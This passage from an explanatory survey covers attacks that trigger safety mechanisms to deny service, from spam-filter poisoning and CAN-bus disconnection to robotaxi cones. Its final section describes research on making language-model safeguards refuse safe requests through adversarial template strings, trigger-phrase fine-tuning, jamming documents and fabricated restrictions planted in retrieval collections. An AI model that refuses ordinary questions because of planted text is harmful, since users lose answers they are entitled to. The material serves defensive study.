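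The attack messages were long, however, so one per cent of the messages made up a much larger share of the text. Nelson and colleagues calculated that when attack messages made up 2 per cent of the mail, those in the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason (2008), who had worked on the 2004 experiment, suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message. He also reported that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since that experiment.

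In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) gave a fuller breakdown for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1 per cent is about ten attack messages. Without an attack, the filter correctly classified 97 per cent of legitimate mail. After the Usenet attack, it classified 47 per cent correctly, labelled 29 per cent unsure and sent 24 per cent to spam. Over the same tests, the share of real spam it caught rose from 80 to 99 per cent, so an administrator who counted only missed spam would have thought the filter had improved.

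A spammer gains from getting legitimate mail blocked if users turn off the filter or search the spam folder for lost mail, because they then see the advertisements again.

### Blocking one particular message

A competitor may prefer to block a single message and leave the filter otherwise working. Suppose the furniture shop is bidding to furnish a hotel. A competitor sends the hotel spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the shop, its products and its employees. When the hotel's filter retrains on this spam, it becomes more likely to block the bid. The hotel's other mail arrives much as before, so nobody has a reason to suspect the filter.

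Nelson and colleagues called this a focused attack and tested it on 20 randomly chosen messages, with an inbox of 5,000 messages. They used 300 attack messages, which is 6 per cent of the inbox, although the paper gives the share as 16 per cent. An attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target message changed its classification 60 per cent of the time. Partial guesses work because the attack raises the scores of the words it includes far more than it lowers the scores of the rest.

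The filter marked many of these messages as unsure, though, which helps the rival less if the hotel's email program leaves unsure messages in the inbox. In the 2010 experiments, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words got 65 per cent of the targets marked as unsure and only 5 per cent marked as spam. With 90 per cent of the words, 79 per cent of the targets went to spam. A rival could plausibly know that many of the words if bids follow a standard template.

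### Two defences

The first defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. The system trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares how well they sort a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the message makes the results much worse, the system leaves it out of the training data.

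In a preliminary test with 50-message quiz sets, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. RONI could therefore reject every attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam. In the larger 2010 test, it again rejected every dictionary message, but also about 3 per cent of ordinary mail. The table shows the share of legitimate messages that the filter classified correctly when attack messages made up 1 per cent of the inbox. For the focused attacks, the figures cover only the messages that the attacker wanted to block.

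| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 5% | 95% |
| Focused, 30% of words guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% of words guessed | 6% | 19% |
| Focused, all words known | 0% | 21% |

RONI does badly against focused attacks because they target a message that hasn't arrived yet. The quiz set contains past mail, and spam full of the furniture shop's product names hardly affects how the filter sorts the hotel's past mail. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages. An unoptimised version also made training about a hundred times slower. Barreno and colleagues warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which are the ones a filter most needs to learn from.

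The second defence keeps the attack messages in the training data and moves the thresholds instead. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when both score above 0.9. The system trains on half of its data, scores the other half, and computes for each possible threshold t

g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

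The quantity g is the share of a threshold's errors that are missed spam. Nelson and colleagues set the upper threshold where g is 0.95, so that the filter misses 19 spam messages for every legitimate one it blocks, and the lower threshold where g is 0.05. They also tried values of 0.90 and 0.10, respectively.

With these thresholds, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam, however strong the dictionary attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount unsure. But it labelled almost all the spam unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1 per cent of the inbox. The user no longer loses legitimate mail but has to separate it from the spam by hand, which helps the spammer almost as much as disabling the filter would.

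A later defence avoids both the slow testing and the wide unsure band. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) models spam as two groups instead of one. In its experiments, almost all the attack messages ended up in the second group, so they barely changed the filter's model of ordinary spam. Accuracy stayed around 90 per cent at every attack strength, while a standard filter's accuracy dropped rapidly. Those attacks were indiscriminate, so the result doesn't show that the method would stop an attack aimed at blocking one particular message.

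### Allergy attacks on network defences

In the mid-2000s, researchers were also building systems to stop the spread of new worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. These systems looked for worms in network traffic and automatically generated signatures, which are patterns that a network's defences can block. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described how an attacker could make such a system block normal traffic, much as an allergic immune system reacts to something harmless.

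One of their targets was Autograph, which first identifies computers that seem infected, mainly because they are scanning the network for other machines. It then looks for patterns in what those computers send and turns the patterns into blocking rules. The attacker's computer scans the network until Autograph treats it as infected, then sends traffic that resembles ordinary requests for a particular service. Autograph generates a rule that blocks ordinary requests too, so legitimate users can no longer reach the service.

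The obvious fix is to check each new signature against a sample of normal traffic and discard any that would block it. RONI's quiz set works on the same principle. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), Chung and Mok presented two attacks that such a check cannot stop as long as normal traffic has certain characteristics, which they said were common in practice.

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) suggested a similar attack on Polygraph, another signature generator. By adding features of innocent traffic to malicious samples, an attacker could make the system block the innocent traffic too. They didn't test this version on a real system, and they noted that automatic generators of worm signatures were not yet widely used.

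### Poisoning filters in use

The best-documented attempts to poison deployed spam filters aim to let spam in. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" so that the filter would accept similar ones. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, also saw people misuse reporting and rating systems against legitimate content. The examples were a flood of one-star ratings for CNN's app and a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, neither of which involved blocked email.

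*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) described availability attacks like the one on SpamBayes as quite rare in the literature. Researchers have since used poisoned fine-tuning data to make language-model safeguards reject harmless requests. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) still cited RONI and the adjustable thresholds as the defences against dictionary attacks, and described focused attacks as a persistent problem. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) included a spam filter among its test cases, but assumed a poisoning budget of 5 to 20 per cent of the training data, far more than the dictionary attack needed.

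Some recent results also depend on wrong labels. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) studied malware detectors that keep learning from newly collected files. When the pipeline labelled the attacker's malicious files as harmless, detection fell, in the worst case to 86 per cent of malware. With correct labels, performance stayed stable. The attack on SpamBayes, however, works with correct labels. The paper's defence, a group of models that screened incoming files, removed 95.6 per cent of the most heavily modified samples but also discarded 15.5 per cent of the clean data.

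The closest evidence about blocking legitimate mail with a modern filter comes from the security company Kaspersky, which attacked its own filter. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes experiments on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious messages until the company can update its rules and scan them again. The network classifies messages by their technical headers and learns from verdicts that the rest of the anti-spam system produces automatically. An attacker can therefore send obvious spam with headers that resemble a rival company's, and the network learns to quarantine the rival's real mail. The attacker needs the text only to get the message labeled as spam, whereas in the SpamBayes experiments the attacker controlled the text and not the headers.

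The attack worked once poisoned messages made up about 5 per cent of the training data. If the network trains on 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send 5 million, and Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect them. The researchers then added a date to the poisoned headers as a marker, so that the network would quarantine the company's mail on that day. This version worked with only 0.1 per cent of the training data poisoned. Several SpamBayes users had once created a similar marker by accident when they trained the filter on old legitimate mail and recent spam, and it learned to treat any message dated 2001 as legitimate.

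Standard accuracy measures barely changed in these experiments. The researchers put the same share of poisoned messages into the test data as into the training data, as would happen in practice, because both come from the same stream of mail. Those messages carried the label "spam", so the network scored well for quarantining them. Comparing the old and new versions' scores for legitimate mail revealed the attack more clearly, because the rival's messages formed a small cluster with unusually high scores. But when the researchers set the marker to a date a year ahead, that comparison found nothing either, since the new version would treat the rival's mail normally until then.

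## Provoking account locks, automatic blocks and emergency stops

An account lock, a network block or a vehicle's emergency stop usually follows a fixed rule, so an attacker only has to produce the event that triggers it. Poisoning a spam filter takes longer, because the filter must retrain before it blocks anything new. The problem is hard to fix because, in most cases, the lock, block or stop is working as its designers intended.

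### Locking someone out of their own account

Suppose the furniture shop locks a customer's account after five wrong passwords in a row, to stop strangers from guessing passwords until one works. The lock applies no matter who enters the wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the customer's email address can trigger it. The customer then can't sign in, even with the right password.

A higher limit makes this harder but gives people trying to break in more guesses. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failures with any one authenticator on an account, such as a password or a code generator. The service must then disable that authenticator, and the owner has to link it to the account again before using it. NIST chose 100 to balance the risk of a correct guess against the need for account recovery. With 100 guesses, an attacker has about a 1 in 10,000 chance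 of guessing a six-digit code. A limit of five would reduce that chance to 1 in 200,000, but a stranger could then lock the account with five wrong entries.

The limit by itself only determines how many requests an attacker needs to lock an account. If the shop has 10,000 customers and an attacker has a list of their addresses, locking every account takes 50,000 requests with a limit of five and a million with a limit of 100, and a program can send either number.

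NIST therefore suggests further measures to make it harder to lock out the owner. The service can require a test that automated programs tend to fail. It can also impose a wait after each failure that grows as the account nears its limit, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. If the waits averaged 20 minutes, 100 attempts would take 33 hours. NIST also recommends clearing the count after a successful sign-in, so a customer who signed in every day would keep the attacker from reaching the limit.

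However, a wait that applies to the whole account also delays the owner, so an attacker who can't lock the account can still make it tedious to use. A service can reduce this problem by also checking whether a login attempt fits the customer's usual behaviour. NIST mentions the network address, location, timing of requests and browser details as signs of this. The shop can use them to slow down a stranger on an unfamiliar computer and let the customer through on their own computer.

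NIST requires a narrower lock for fingerprint and face checks. After five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes, the system must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, it must turn off the biometric check and offer another method if the user has one set up. Since NIST also requires services to provide a non-biometric alternative, an attacker who deliberately fails the fingerprint check can disable it but not lock the owner out.

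### Turning a censor on other people

The shop can at least change its own login rules, but when a national censor controls the safety mode, neither the victim nor the website's operator can change how it works.

Some countries automatically inspect internet traffic that crosses their borders and cut off connections that carry forbidden content. Some of these systems then keep blocking even harmless traffic between the same two computers for a minute or more, which researchers call residual censorship. In 2021, Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues showed in *Your Censor is My Censor* that an outsider could use this to stop two innocent parties from communicating.

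The attack relies on forged sender addresses. Each packet of data sent over the internet carries a sender address, and some networks let a sender use someone else's. The attacker sends a forbidden request labelled with the victim's address, and the censor blocks the victim.

Every censorship system that Bock and colleagues studied acted on a forbidden request even without the complete exchange of messages that opens a connection in TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Requiring that exchange would make forgery difficult, because the server replies to the address on the packet, and a forger who used someone else's address normally never sees the reply and can't complete the exchange. Bock and colleagues think censors would find it hard to add this requirement, because traffic in each direction can take a different route and a given piece of equipment may handle only one direction.

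Bock and colleagues found residual censorship in China, Iran and Kazakhstan, usually lasting one to three minutes. They then used a server in Seattle to attack their own machines in 17 places around the world, repeating each attack 20 times.

| Censor | How often the attack worked | Traffic needed to keep up the block |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Every time, against every victim | About 420 kilobits per second |
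| Kazakhstan, encrypted web requests | Every time, against every victim | About 1,900 kilobits per second |
| Kazakhstan, unencrypted web requests | Every time against 8 victims, never against the other 8 | About 630 kilobits per second |
| China | From 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the victim, server and protocol | As little as four packets every three minutes |

The traffic figures for Iran and Kazakhstan are calculations. Censors in those countries block only a single connection, identified in part by the victim's source port, a number the victim's computer assigns to it. The researchers gave their attacker this number, but a real attacker would have to try all 65,535 possible ports. An ordinary home connection could still carry that much traffic. One of China's systems ignores the source port and blocks all traffic from the victim to one service on the server, so a few packets are enough.

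The attacker usually has to be on the same side of the censor as the victim, and traffic from both must pass through the same equipment. This probably explains the uneven results in Kazakhstan and China. The attacker also can't check whether the block worked.

In Iran and Kazakhstan, the victim's computer helps prolong the block, because it automatically resends unanswered packets and any matching packet restarts the censor's timer. Bock and colleagues advise victims to stop trying to connect for a few minutes, or to use a proxy, which gives them a different address.

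In their online summary, Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real-world use of the attack, but that it would be extremely difficult to detect. They reported the problem to several national computer emergency teams and never heard back. A related study by Bock, Alaraj and colleagues found that attackers can also use censorship systems and ordinary firewalls to flood third parties with traffic.

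At least once before, outsiders have influenced what a real censor blocked. Bock and colleagues recount that in 2014 the developers of VPN Gate, a service that helps people get around censorship, noticed that China's firewall was automatically blocking the addresses on their server list. They added innocent addresses to the list, and the firewall blocked those too. For two days they could choose which addresses it blocked, until the censor began checking that each one belonged to a VPN server.

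### Disconnecting a healthy part of a car

A modern car contains many small computers that control parts such as the engine and brakes. They usually share a network called CAN, on which every computer can receive every message. A faulty computer could fill this network with errors and block the others' messages, so each computer counts its own errors and disconnects itself if there are too many.

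*Error Handling of In-vehicle Networks Makes Them Vulnerable* (Cho and Shin, 2016) showed how an attacker can use this rule to disconnect a working component. A component adds 8 to its count when it detects an error in a message it is sending, and subtracts 1 when a message gets through. Above 127 it enters a restricted intermediate state, and above 255 it leaves the network. The count therefore tends to rise towards disconnection when more than one in nine of the component's transmissions fail.

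The attacker, who already controls another component on the network, sends messages that collide with the victim's. The victim compares what it sent with what appears on the wire, finds a difference and raises its own error count. It then resends the message automatically, as the computers in Iran and Kazakhstan did, and the collision happens again. One attack message can therefore push the count from 0 to 128 within a few milliseconds, and further collisions take it past 255.

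On a test network of three small circuit boards, the attack disconnected the victim in all 1,000 trials, typically in about a fifth of a second. Cho and Shin then tested the attack on a stationary 2013 Honda Accord and a 2016 Hyundai Sonata. They pushed one of the Honda's own components into the intermediate state in 13 of 15 attempts and one of the Hyundai's in 14 of 15. They demonstrated full disconnection only on a component they had added to each car. Because they could time their messages to collide with those of the original components, they concluded that repeating the attack would eventually disconnect those components too.

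What happens next depends on the manufacturer and the part. Some components reconnect automatically. According to Cho and Shin, in most cases the car enters a "limp home" mode with preset values, limited engine speed and warning lights, and needs a visit to an authorised workshop.

Cryptographic checks on messages don't stop this attack, because the collision interrupts the message before any component can verify it. The attack is also hard to distinguish from a fault through monitoring, since bad wiring can cause a long run of errors too. Cho and Shin's defence uses a sign that a fault can't produce. Only one component may send messages with a given identifier, so if the victim's message fails and another with the same identifier succeeds at that moment, someone else must have sent the second message. A component that sees this after 16 errors in a row resets its error count. On the test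 network, the victim then stayed connected and mostly remained in its normal state.

### Driving software that stops for cardboard boxes

An attacker may be able to stop a self-driving car without access to its network. The car's software decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes based partly on objects beside the road, where anyone can leave them.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe PlanFuzz, a tool they built to search for harmless objects that make driving software stop or abandon a manoeuvre. They tested two versions of Baidu's Apollo and one of Autoware, both open-source systems.

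Any car should stop if someone puts a box in front of it, so the researchers first had to define which stops were unreasonable. For each manoeuvre, they wrote rules describing objects that should not affect the car's decision, such as boxes entirely outside the lane. PlanFuzz then placed simulated objects that followed those rules, measured how close the software came to changing its decision, and adjusted the objects to push the software closer to a change. It found each flaw in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

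PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of those eight by stopping it permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. The flaws in the newer Apollo version were also present in its successor, the latest release at the time.

One flaw in Apollo can make it treat an empty lane as blocked even when the lane is wide enough for the car. The software uses a car width of 2.11 metres and keeps 0.4 metres from any stationary object. If a box sits just outside the line on each side of a 2.7-metre lane, the software subtracts 0.4 metres twice and calculates 1.9 metres of free space, which is less than the car's width.

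Wan and colleagues ran three of the attacks in a simulator with the complete driving systems:

- Autoware stopped about ten metres before cardboard boxes that stood well clear of the lane. It was still there half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never move.
- Apollo stopped at an empty four-way intersection because of parked bicycles beside the road. It treated them as traffic that had arrived first and waited for them to go.
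- Apollo gave up a necessary lane change because another car was following closely behind in its own lane, although the lane it wanted to enter was empty.

They also drove a sensor-equipped car by hand past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park, then gave the recorded data to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame. The flaw therefore doesn't depend on simulated sensors, although no self-driving car actually stopped in the test.

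Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. The other eight came from overly cautious safety margins or assumptions about what other road users would do. Reducing a margin could make the car less safe, so the researchers suggested two ideas for future work: margins that shrink at lower speeds, or software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects. All the systems they tested used hand-written rules, so the results don't show how often a planner that learns from driving data would make the same errors.

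### Traffic cones and robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous protest group in San Francisco called Safe Street Rebel stopped commercial robotaxis just as easily, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars were run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned by General Motors. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* described two masked people placing a cone on an empty car, which stayed where it was with its side lights flashing orange. The group had done this dozens of times over a few months, and a car would normally remain still until someone removed the cone.

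The protesters objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reported that they called their campaign the "Week of Cone" and timed it for a state decision on whether to let the two companies expand. They argued that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, Cruise responded that the cones had little effect on its fleet but could cause congestion, and Waymo called the protests "vandalism". The regulator later approved the expansion by three votes to one.

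Neither company told reporters why a cone could disable its cars. Wan told the US broadcaster NPR, in a story republished by KQED, that developers program driverless cars to be very cautious because a safety violation would be so serious. However, Wan's own research used open-source software rather than the companies' systems. A cone on the bonnet may also block a sensor, in which case stopping could be the right response.

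The tactic still works. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (November 2026) reported that a man in Denver had repeatedly trapped Waymo's cars behind cones, thrown eggs at them and left. According to Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026), he first stops his own car in front of the taxi, then sets out cones, which Waymo's cars treat as marking areas they must not enter. Waymo estimated the total cost at roughly $2,000. Prosecutors did not bring charges because they saw no damage and therefore no crime, but they were still gathering evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him.

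The man's motive is unknown. His car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, one of Waymo's competitors. Wan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a rival company might use such attacks to gain an advantage, but nothing in the reports shows that Lyft was involved.

Safe Street Rebel told its supporters to make sure the cars were empty, but other people may not check. In July 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that vandalism of a Waymo in San Francisco had left a passenger helpless and in grave danger. A car that won't drive towards people or obstacles can't take its passenger away from an attacker who stands in front of it.

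### Who controls the evidence and who can restore service

| Safety mode | Who can trigger it | What it takes | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account lock | Anyone who knows the username | Up to 100 wrong passwords | The owner, through account recovery |
| Residual censorship | Someone who can forge the victim's address and share their route | A few packets, or a steady stream of them | It expires, unless the attacker or the victim's computer renews it |
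| Component disconnection | Someone who controls another component in the car | A few well-timed messages | The component itself or a workshop |
| Stop for roadside objects | Anyone beside the road | Boxes or parked bicycles | Anyone who moves the objects |
| Robotaxi stop | Anyone in the street | One traffic cone | Anyone who removes the cone |

The car network is by far the hardest of these to attack, because the attacker must break into a component first. People can set off the other triggers without special access, and the roadside ones require no technical skill.

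In several of these cases the evidence is genuine, but the system misjudges who or what caused it. Someone other than the owner typed the wrong password, or a component's messages failed although the component was healthy. Better identification helps, so a login service can check for a familiar browser and Cho and Shin's defence can check for a second sender. It helps less with a real cone, because the car has to respect cones whoever put them there. Text that a stranger plants to make a language model refuse can pose the same difficulty if the text really is dangerous.

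The robotaxi stop is the easiest to end, but the car can't remove the cone from its bonnet, so the operator has to rely on a passer-by or send someone. Meanwhile, the person who placed the cone can move on to the next car. Remote staff don't always help. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that, with no attacker involved, got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. It called remote operators twice, which made the situation worse, and its passenger was delayed by more than ten minutes before a roadside crew arrived.

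## Experiments on language-model safeguards

The 0.4-metre margin that makes Apollo stop beside a box is in its public code, but a language model learns from examples when to refuse, so researchers have to find its triggers by experiment. Since 2024, they have made safeguards deny service by adding text that makes safe requests look unsafe, by planting documents that give a model a reason to refuse, and by prolonging a guard model's analysis until its verdict comes too late.

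### Making safe requests look unsafe

Zhang and colleagues began with the prompt template, the standard text that a program wraps around whatever the user types. Suppose the furniture shop's staff use a writing tool that adds a sentence about tone to each request before sending it to a language model. The tool keeps that sentence in a settings file. An attacker who can edit the file adds a short string of words, which the tool then sends to the server with every request. The safeguard on the server reads the request and the template together.

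Let f be the safeguard, which returns 1 for unsafe text and 0 for safe text. If t is the original template and t′ the altered one, the attacker wants

f(m + t) = 0 and f(m + t′) = 1

for every safe request m. A string that blocked a single request would only be a nuisance, but one that meets this condition shuts the user out completely.

The attacker needs a way into the settings file, such as a flaw in the tool or a doctored template that the user installs. The attacker also needs a string that triggers the safeguard. In a white-box attack, the attacker finds this string using the safeguard's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download Llama Guard's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send requests and read the replies.

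Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds on general questions, programming tasks, maths problems, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. They ran each attack 20 times and averaged the results. The table shows the share of safe requests that each safeguard rejected for each position of the string.

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | String at the end | String at the start | String at a random point |
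|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | White-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

When the researchers allowed only English words, the white-box strings for Llama Guard 3 averaged just 30 characters and made it block 97.4 per cent of safe requests. It blocked 9 per cent in the ordinary test described earlier, which had no attacker. Also banning a list of toxic words made the strings longer but no less effective.

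Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to attack than the one before, which suggests that its developers weren't testing for false positives provoked by attackers. Short requests were also easier to block than long ones, perhaps because the added string makes up more of the safeguard's input when the request is short.

A string that worked on one safeguard often failed on another. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 made its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, block 65.8 per cent of safe requests, but made GPT-4o block only 0.7 per cent. An attacker who couldn't query GPT-4o would therefore have gained almost nothing by developing strings on Llama Guard 3.

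The researchers also attacked the model itself through fine-tuning (further training on new examples). As with the poisoned spam filters, the attacker supplies some of the training data. After training on ten examples of safe requests followed by refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4 per cent of safe requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2.3 per cent. A second version used 20 examples to teach the model to refuse whenever a certain harmless phrase appeared. With that phrase in the template, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8 per cent and GPT-4o 12.5 per cent. This version requires access to both the training data and the victim's template.

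Zhang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons better. They didn't test this explanation, and the models differ in many other ways.

They also tried two defences from research on jailbreaks. One makes random changes to a prompt before the safeguard reads it, to try to break the attacker's string. The other adds protective text to counteract the attack. These defences could bring the attack's success rate down to about 40 per cent, but they made the safeguard less accurate. In the worst cases it caught fewer than 30 per cent of unsafe prompts and wrongly blocked more than 10 per cent of safe ones, even without an attack. The researchers advised protecting the user's software and checking the template by hand if many requests suddenly fail, because deleting the string ends the attack.

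Someone who can edit files on a victim's computer can usually do worse than make a chatbot refuse requests. Zhang and colleagues reply that an altered template is harder to notice than a crashing program. That is true, but the attack still has a narrow use. The result matters more as early evidence that an attacker can raise a safeguard's false-positive rate far above its usual level.

In later experiments, the attacker did not need access to the victim's computer. In *From Shield to Target*, researchers planted text in an AI coding agent's project files. The agent's safety check then rated some ordinary actions as medium or high risk, although it had given no high ratings in the runs without planted text. An agent that blocks actions rated risky would have stopped legitimate work.

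Fetched text can trigger a safety filter even when nobody has planted anything in it. In February 2026, a user of Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry who posts as JDA (2026) reported that search results fetched by an agent kept triggering the platform's violence filter. Rewriting the agent's instructions in clinical language helped only partly, because the filter still reacted to the search results.

### Blocking an answer with a planted document

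Search results reach many language models through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which lets a model answer from documents that weren't in its training data. A typical system works like this:

1. An embedding model, E, converts every document in a collection into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a question q arrives, the system converts it in the same way and gives each document d a score, sim(E(q), E(d)), for how similar it is to the question.
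3. The system takes the k documents with the highest scores, often five, and gives them to the language model along with the question.
4. The language model writes an answer based on those documents.

If a customer asks the shop's assistant whether a bookcase needs to be fixed to the wall, the system might retrieve the assembly guide, the product page and three reviews. Anyone who can post a review can try to get it included among those five documents. To block the answer, a planted review has to be retrieved and then make the model decline, even though the retrieved assembly guide contains the answer.

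Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, called this jamming. They suggested that a business might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or a person might use it to hide a criminal record. A refusal also attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because nobody can fact-check it and language models often decline to answer anyway.

The attacker can add one document to the collection, edit it repeatedly and query the system, but doesn't know which language model or embedding model the system uses. The attacker must also know the exact wording of the question they want to block. This is realistic when questions come from a standard questionnaire, but less so when they come from a shop's customers.

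The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used collections of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and 8.8 million web documents, with 100 questions for each collection. They counted a question as blocked only if the system had answered it before the attack. Their main method refined each planted document by automated trial and error against the target system. It blocked 28 to 73 per cent of questions, depending on the model and settings. The system retrieved the planted document for its intended question more than 97 per cent of the time and never for any other question in the test.

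A simpler attack planted an instruction to refuse. It required fewer resources and blocked up to 90 per cent of questions, but it only works on models that follow instructions in third-party content.

The researchers tried to elicit three kinds of reply: that the documents lacked the information, that an answer might be harmful, or that it might be misleading. The first also leaves the customer without an answer, but it isn't a safety refusal.

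The attack was much weaker against systems other than the one the researchers had developed it on. Documents made for one small model blocked answers to at most 19 per cent of questions on another small model, and at most 13 per cent on larger and commercial ones. When the researchers attacked three commercial models directly, with ten questions each, they blocked three answers from GPT-4o mini, one from GPT-4o and three from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

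Llama-2-7B was the easiest of three small models to jam, even though DecodingTrust, a set of safety tests, ranked it the most trustworthy of the three. Shafran and colleagues argued that such tests partly reward reluctance to answer, which is what jamming exploits. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result shows that a high safety score doesn't guarantee resistance to jamming.

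### How the defences against jamming performed

The planted documents from the trial-and-error method looked like gibberish, so a simple check could find them. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here xᵢ is the i-th of the text's n tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. A jumble of words scores higher than natural prose. The planted documents averaged 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents.

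Rewording the question before the search also reduced the share of blocked questions to 16 per cent or less. But even without an attack, between 5 and 14 per cent of questions that the system could otherwise answer went unanswered once reworded. In one case, the automatic rewording translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and the model then interpreted it as a question about Passover.

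Retrieving ten documents instead of three cut the attack's success rate from 72 to 26 per cent on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60 to 51 per cent on Llama-2-7B.

The researchers also tested two training methods, SecAlign and StruQ, that teach a model not to follow instructions in third-party content. SecAlign reduced the main attack's success rate to between 5 and 20 per cent in a test with 20 questions, but it may make a model ignore some legitimate instructions. StruQ stopped many planted instructions, but the main attack succeeded more often in most tests because it didn't rely on instructions.

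Shafran and colleagues left open whether someone could write a blocking document that contained no instructions and looked natural to both people and software. Such a document would pass the perplexity check, and training a model to resist planted instructions would not stop it.

### Why one document can affect several models

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that fabricated documents can make a language model refuse harmless questions. The documents read like ordinary reference material but present the subject of the question as restricted. For example, a fabricated record of a court order can make a question about someone's identity look like a request to break the law. The document supplies a false fact that, if true, could be a good reason to refuse, rather than an instruction to refuse.

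The attack can work on several models because their developers train them to avoid many of the same things, a similarity Li and colleagues call alignment homogeneity. Companies write their own safety policies, but the policies overlap on physical harm, social bias and legal compliance. A document that makes one model treat an answer as a legal risk is therefore likely to do the same to another. By contrast, a string of gibberish exploits quirks in one model's parameters, which a different model may not share.

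The attacker in this study never queries the target system. They develop each document on their own substitute system and then add it to the target's collection, one document per question. Each document took an average of nine language-model calls. When Li and colleagues ran the earlier jamming attack for comparison, it needed 3,913 calls, which the operator of a real system might notice.

Li and colleagues tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, on 200 questions from each of three public datasets. They excluded questions that a model couldn't answer even when it wasn't under attack. The table shows the share of questions blocked on GPT-5.2, with figures in brackets for a system that screened new documents for prompt injection before adding them.

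| Planted document | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error (Shafran and colleagues) | 21.5% (5.0%) | 19.5% (4.6%) | 25.2% (6.5%) |
| Malicious instruction | 5.6% (0.0%) | 2.0% (2.0%) | 4.6% (3.1%) |
| Safety warning with an instruction to refuse | 25.0% (0.0%) | 8.5% (1.3%) | 87.7% (0.0%) |
| False restriction (Li and colleagues) | 76.3% (73.1%) | 68.5% (67.8%) | 94.5% (76.0%) |

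The older attacks are much less effective on newer models. The malicious instruction blocked answers to 74.8 per cent of Natural Questions queries on Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, but only 5.6 per cent on GPT-5.2. The safety warning still worked very well on HotpotQA. The screening program caught nearly all the successful documents, because they contained explicit instructions, but it caught few of the false restrictions.

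Most attacks had more trouble influencing the model than getting their document retrieved. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.2's system retrieved the trial-and-error document for 96.3 per cent of questions, but the attack blocked only 21.5 per cent. The system retrieved the false-restriction document less often, for 82.4 per cent of questions, but that attack blocked 76.3 per cent because GPT-5.2 nearly always declined to answer once it had the document.

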